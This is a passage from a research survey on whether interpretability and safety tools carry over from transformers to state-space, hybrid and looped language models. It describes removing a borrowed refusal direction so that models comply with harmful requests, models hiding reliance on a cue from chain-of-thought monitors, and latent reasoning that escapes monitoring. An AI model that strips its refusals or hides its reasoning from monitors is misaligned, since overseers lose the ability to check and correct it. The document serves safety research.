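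There is a simple reason to expect some tools to transfer. Most modern architectures have a residual stream, a list of numbers for each token to which every layer adds its output:

h_(l+1) = h_l + F_l(h_l)

F_l is an attention layer or an MLP in a transformer, and a state-space layer in Mamba. A tool that only reads or changes h can work the same way whatever F_l is.

Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, tried three such tools on Mamba and on RWKV, another recurrent design. In the first, steering, researchers average h over answers that show some behaviour, subtract the average over answers that do not, and add a multiple of the difference to h while the model runs. Paulo and colleagues compared a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba model with BTLM, a transformer of about the same size trained on the same text collection. They gave both models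 the same chat training and tested seven behaviours, including refusal, sycophancy and resistance to being shut down.

Steering changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba and 0.2 in the transformer. It had little or no effect on refusal and sycophancy, so the comparison provides little evidence about those two behaviours. In larger models, steering had a smaller but more consistent effect on RWKV than on Llama 2, though those two models also differed in their training. Recurrent models also have a fixed-size memory, which transformers lack. Steering this memory worked too, but steering it together with the residual stream added only a little.

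The tuned lens decodes a model's intermediate layers into predictions of the next token. For each layer l, researchers train a matrix A_l and a vector b_l so that applying the model's usual output step to A_l·h_l + b_l, where h_l is the layer's hidden state, comes as close as possible to the final prediction. In Mamba and RWKV, as in transformers, these predictions improved steadily from layer to layer. Mamba's early predictions were worse, which Paulo and colleagues attribute to its use of the same table to convert tokens to vectors and vectors back to tokens, which makes its early layers decode to the input.

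The third tool is the most relevant to deception. Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned Mamba and BTLM on eleven tasks to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and wrongly when it contained Bob. They trained probes on easy questions with Alice, then tested whether the probes could identify the right answers to hard questions with Bob, which the model answered wrongly.

The probes were scored by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The average AUROC across eight variants of the method was 0.71 for Mamba and 0.67 for the transformer. The task mattered far more than the architecture. Both models averaged 0.92 on judging sentiment and about 0.5 on squaring numbers. A related detector, which flags unusual internal activity, did slightly worse on Mamba (0.76 to 0.82) than on the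 transformer (0.81 to 0.85).

This is good evidence that simple probes transfer, since the training text and fine-tuning were matched. But a model that gives wrong answers whenever a certain name appears is a crude stand-in for one that deceives people for its own reasons.

### Shared features and circuits

*Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) compares what two architectures represent, using Pythia, a transformer with 160 million parameters, and a Mamba model with 130 million. Both were trained on the Pile with the same tokenizer. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a model's activity as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. A feature might respond to digits or to a particular word ending.

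For each Pythia feature, they searched for the Mamba feature whose activity correlated most closely with it over a million tokens. As baselines, they repeated the comparison with a second Pythia model that differed only in its random seed, and with a second autoencoder trained on the original Pythia.

| Compared with Pythia's features | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Features of Mamba | 0.74 |
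| Features of Pythia trained with another seed | 0.76 |
| Features from a second autoencoder on the same Pythia | 0.81 |

Changing the architecture therefore lowered the match by only 0.02 more than changing the seed did. The Mamba comparison had a small advantage because Mamba has twice as many layers, which gave twice as many features to choose from. Simple features, such as those for a single token, matched best, while more complex ones usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. Features relevant to safety, such as one for an intention to deceive, are probably among the complex ones, so the average may overstate how well they match.

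The team also studied how Mamba continues a repeated pattern. If a text contains A followed by B, and A appears again, a language model tends to predict B. Transformers mostly do this with two attention heads. The first attaches information about the previous token to each token. The second, called an induction head, uses that information to find what followed A last time.

To find Mamba's version, the researchers replaced the activity along one path through the network with activity from a slightly different text and measured how much the score for B fell. The memory in layer 17 of 24 mattered most. A short convolution in that layer combines A and B and writes them into the memory at the token after B. When A appears again, the model retrieves B from the memory.

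Both architectures use much the same method, but with different parts. A researcher who knew only the transformer version would look for attention heads in the other architecture and find none. Wang, Ge and colleagues found this correspondence by hand for one simple ability and did not quantify how close it is.

A later paper, *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (Mohan, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), reports much less in common, with only 5% of features transferable between Mamba and GPT-2. But the two models were trained on different text, and the study used a much smaller autoencoder to extract features, so the figure does not isolate the effect of architecture.

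Their main result came from steering Mamba. They identified a bottleneck in layer 20, and multiplying some of the activity there by 2 or 5 improved performance. Similar interventions raised scores by an average of 8.27% across seven state-space models and six benchmarks. This tested ability, not safety, but it shows that researchers can find useful places to intervene in a model without attention heads.

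### Refusal and deception

The most direct test of a safety mechanism is in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, where Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) tried to use a transformer's refusal direction in other architectures. They gave Llama 3.1 and a second model the same prompts and found the rotation that best aligned the two models' internal activity. They then used that rotation to map Llama 3.1's refusal direction into the second model and removed it there. If the direction controls refusal in the second model, removing it should make that model comply with harmful requests.

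| Model, and where they removed the direction | Harmful requests answered before | After removing the refusal direction | After removing a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Mamba | 10.5% | 44.0% | 9.0% |
| RWKV-6 | 3.0% | 54.7% | 32.3% |
| Zamba2, Mamba layers | 8.9% | 93.3% | 22.8% |
| Zamba2, attention layers | 8.9% | 16.7% | 8.9% |

In Falcon-Mamba, a pure state-space model, the borrowed direction worked about as well as the model's own, which gave 41.5%. The result for RWKV-6 is weaker, because removing a random direction also did a lot of damage. In Zamba2, a hybrid, nearly all the effect came from the Mamba layers, so a safety team that worked on the attention layers, as is usual for transformers, would have missed most of it.

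Researchers had to choose the layers and the strength of the intervention again for each model. They also had to estimate the direction from a layer's output before it was added to the residual stream, because directions estimated from the stream itself tended to produce broken text. But recalibration needed little data. With 4 to 64 labelled prompts from the new model, a direction taken from another model detected unfamiliar kinds of harm better than one estimated from those prompts alone.

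Bosco and Srinivasan also built a defence that strengthens the refusal direction whenever a detector finds a harmful prompt. It cut the success of one jailbreak on Falcon-Mamba from 98% to 5%, but returning a fixed refusal when the detector fired worked just as well. The detectors carried over less well. The one for RWKV-6 completely missed a well-known jailbreak prompt. The one in Zamba2's Mamba layers fired on every harmless prompt that had a jailbreak template around it, even after extra training that fixed this problem elsewhere. The models were public and had different training data, so differences between them may not come from architecture.

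Evidence on deception is thinner. *Rift* (2026) reports that a probe trained on lies told by one model family can detect lies in another, but less reliably when the test controlled for answer length. Different model families can also share an architecture, as Llama and Mistral do, since both are transformers. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on hybrids, since its best probes on Qwen3.5 detected sabotage better than monitors that read only the model's actions.

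Among these studies, only Paulo and colleagues compared sycophancy across architectures, and they found that steering barely affected it. None of the studies tests whether architecture changes a model's tendency to hack rewards.

### An experiment that would separate architecture from training

Researchers could test this better by training a transformer, a state-space model and a hybrid of the same size on the same text, then giving them identical fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. They would tune the learning rate separately for each architecture, measure refusal, sycophancy, deception and reward hacking, and check whether probes and steering worked equally well on each model.

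Each architecture would need several training runs with different seeds, because two runs of the same design can also behave differently. If the rate of some behaviour varies between seeds with a standard deviation of s, the number of runs per architecture needed to detect a difference d is roughly

n = 2 × (2.8 × s / d)²

for an 80% chance of detection at the usual 5% significance level. If s were 3 percentage points, detecting a 5-point difference would take about six runs of each architecture. Detecting a 2-point difference would take about 35.

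Training three 1-billion-parameter models six times each, on 100 billion tokens per run, would use about 10^22 FLOPs, or one ten-thousandth of a large training run today. The main drawback is that models this small may not be capable enough to deceive or hack rewards in interesting ways. To study larger models, researchers could start from existing pairs, such as Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid, and repeat only the later training with several seeds. Each architecture would then have only one pretraining run, so they could not rule out luck in pretraining as the cause of any difference.

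Even a clear result would cover only the architectures in the experiment, and would be weak evidence about a design that reasons differently.

### Reasoning that nobody can read

Many current models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and a developer can have another AI model read it for signs of misbehaviour. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere give two reasons why this can work. Models tend to reason in writing, and on hard enough tasks a transformer has to.

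The second reason comes from the architecture. Within a transformer, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. The only way to get a result from the last layer back to the first is to write a token and read it again. A model with L layers can therefore carry out only about L sequential steps, one per layer, before it writes a token, but about n × L steps if it writes n tokens. A task that needs more than about L sequential steps must leave some trace in the text.

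Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that this does not guarantee safety. The text might look harmless while the incriminating part of the reasoning stays inside the model, and some harmful actions may need little reasoning. They also list ways training could make the text less informative in an ordinary transformer, such as by rewarding short or harmless-looking reasoning.

Latent reasoning would remove the architectural reason for models to write out their thoughts. A latent-reasoning model can feed its internal state back into its own layers without first turning it into a word, so it can take many reasoning steps without producing text for a monitor to read. Each step could also pass much more information to the next. With a vocabulary of 50,000, a written token carries at most 15.6 bits, while an internal state of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each could in principle carry 65,536 bits, about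 4,200 times as many. Korbak and colleagues warn that such models might not need to put any of their thoughts into words.

Ordinary recurrent layers pose a milder version of the problem, because their memory passes from token to token within a layer and never from a later layer back to an earlier one. But a hybrid model with the modified Gated DeltaNet layers described earlier can track a long list of swaps without writing out any steps, so it needs less written reasoning than a transformer on such tasks.

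Looped models lie between ordinary transformers and models that reason entirely in a latent state. They run some of their layers several times for each token, reusing the same weights. The effective depth is

L_eff = L_fixed + T × L_loop

where L_fixed is the number of layers used once, L_loop the number in the loop, and T the number of passes. Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, a looped model from ByteDance, has 48 layers and normally runs them all four times, for an effective depth of 192. Looping raises the limit on unwritten reasoning but does not remove it.

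Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, tested whether more loops make a model's reasoning harder to monitor. They gave Ouro models questions with a cue, such as a user's guess that happened to be right, and had a monitor check whether the written reasoning admitted to using it. A model may also find the answer by itself, so they first calculated the smallest share of correct answers that must be due to the cue:

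R = (accuracy with the cue − accuracy without it) / accuracy with the cue

The monitorability score is the share of correct answers in which the monitor detects that the model relied on the cue, divided by R and capped at 100%. If accuracy rises from 20% to 80% with the cue, R is 0.75. If the monitor detects this reliance in 60% of the correct answers, the score is 80%.

The score fell on three of eight tasks when the researchers both told the model to conceal the cue and doubled the number of loops. The figures below are for the smaller Ouro model, which has 1.4 billion parameters.

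| Task | 4 loops | 8 loops |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9% | 41.8% |
| Science | 40.8% | 23.6% |
| Engineering | 54.4% | 43.6% |

The other five tasks showed no such consistent fall. Changes in accuracy did not explain the pattern. But eight loops is twice Ouro's default, so some of the effect may come from running the model in an unusual way. The logic task also had only 50 questions. When the team compared looped models with ordinary ones of similar size or depth, they found no evidence that the looped models were less monitorable overall. The models in that comparison differed in their training, which could hide an effect in either direction.

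The question has become more pressing in 2026. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang report that, according to OpenAI researchers, GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is substantially less monitorable than earlier models'. Some people have speculated that the model is looped, which could explain the difference. A simpler explanation is that more capable models can solve more problems without writing out the steps. Earlier work had found that monitorability tends to fall as capability rises. Without public details of the architecture, outsiders cannot tell how much each explanation contributes.

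Developers could lose an important safety argument if the trend continues. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) considers how a developer might use monitoring in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The argument works only if models keep reasoning in text that a monitor can understand, or if another model can translate their internal reasoning into such text. The developer must also show that the model cannot cause a catastrophe without written reasoning, and a deeper or looped architecture makes that harder.

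### What automated search would change

An automated search can produce unfamiliar designs much faster than people can study them, but safety researchers would need to study only the few that developers put into use. Frequent changes of architecture would be a bigger problem, because each new one could arrive before anyone had adapted the tools to the last. Research already lags behind some new designs. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) notes that diffusion language models, which produce text by refining it over several steps, have received less interpretability research than ordinary language models, although they are becoming competitive.

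The searches described earlier scored designs mainly on loss, accuracy and speed. ASI-Arch also rewarded simplicity, but simple code does not guarantee readable reasoning, since a loop takes only a line or two to add. The way a search compares candidates could also favour hidden reasoning. If all candidates have the same number of parameters and training tokens but can use different amounts of compute, a looped design can do extra computation without being penalised for it. Giving every candidate the same compute would reduce that advantage.

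A developer could rule out some risks before training anything. A program can often determine from a design's code how many layers a token passes through and whether internal states feed back into earlier layers. The search could then reject designs above a chosen limit, just as ASI-Arch rejects code that gives a model access to later tokens. This might exclude some of the most capable designs, so a company in a close race would have a reason to relax the limit.

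Adding a monitorability score to the search objective would be riskier. The search for Context-First DeltaNet favoured designs that did well on a flawed retrieval test, and a search could exploit a flawed monitorability test in the same way. Using the monitorability test only on the finalists would be safer. Korbak and colleagues recommend that developers consider whether to go ahead with a new architecture if its chain of thought is not monitorable, and explain their decision publicly if they deploy the model.
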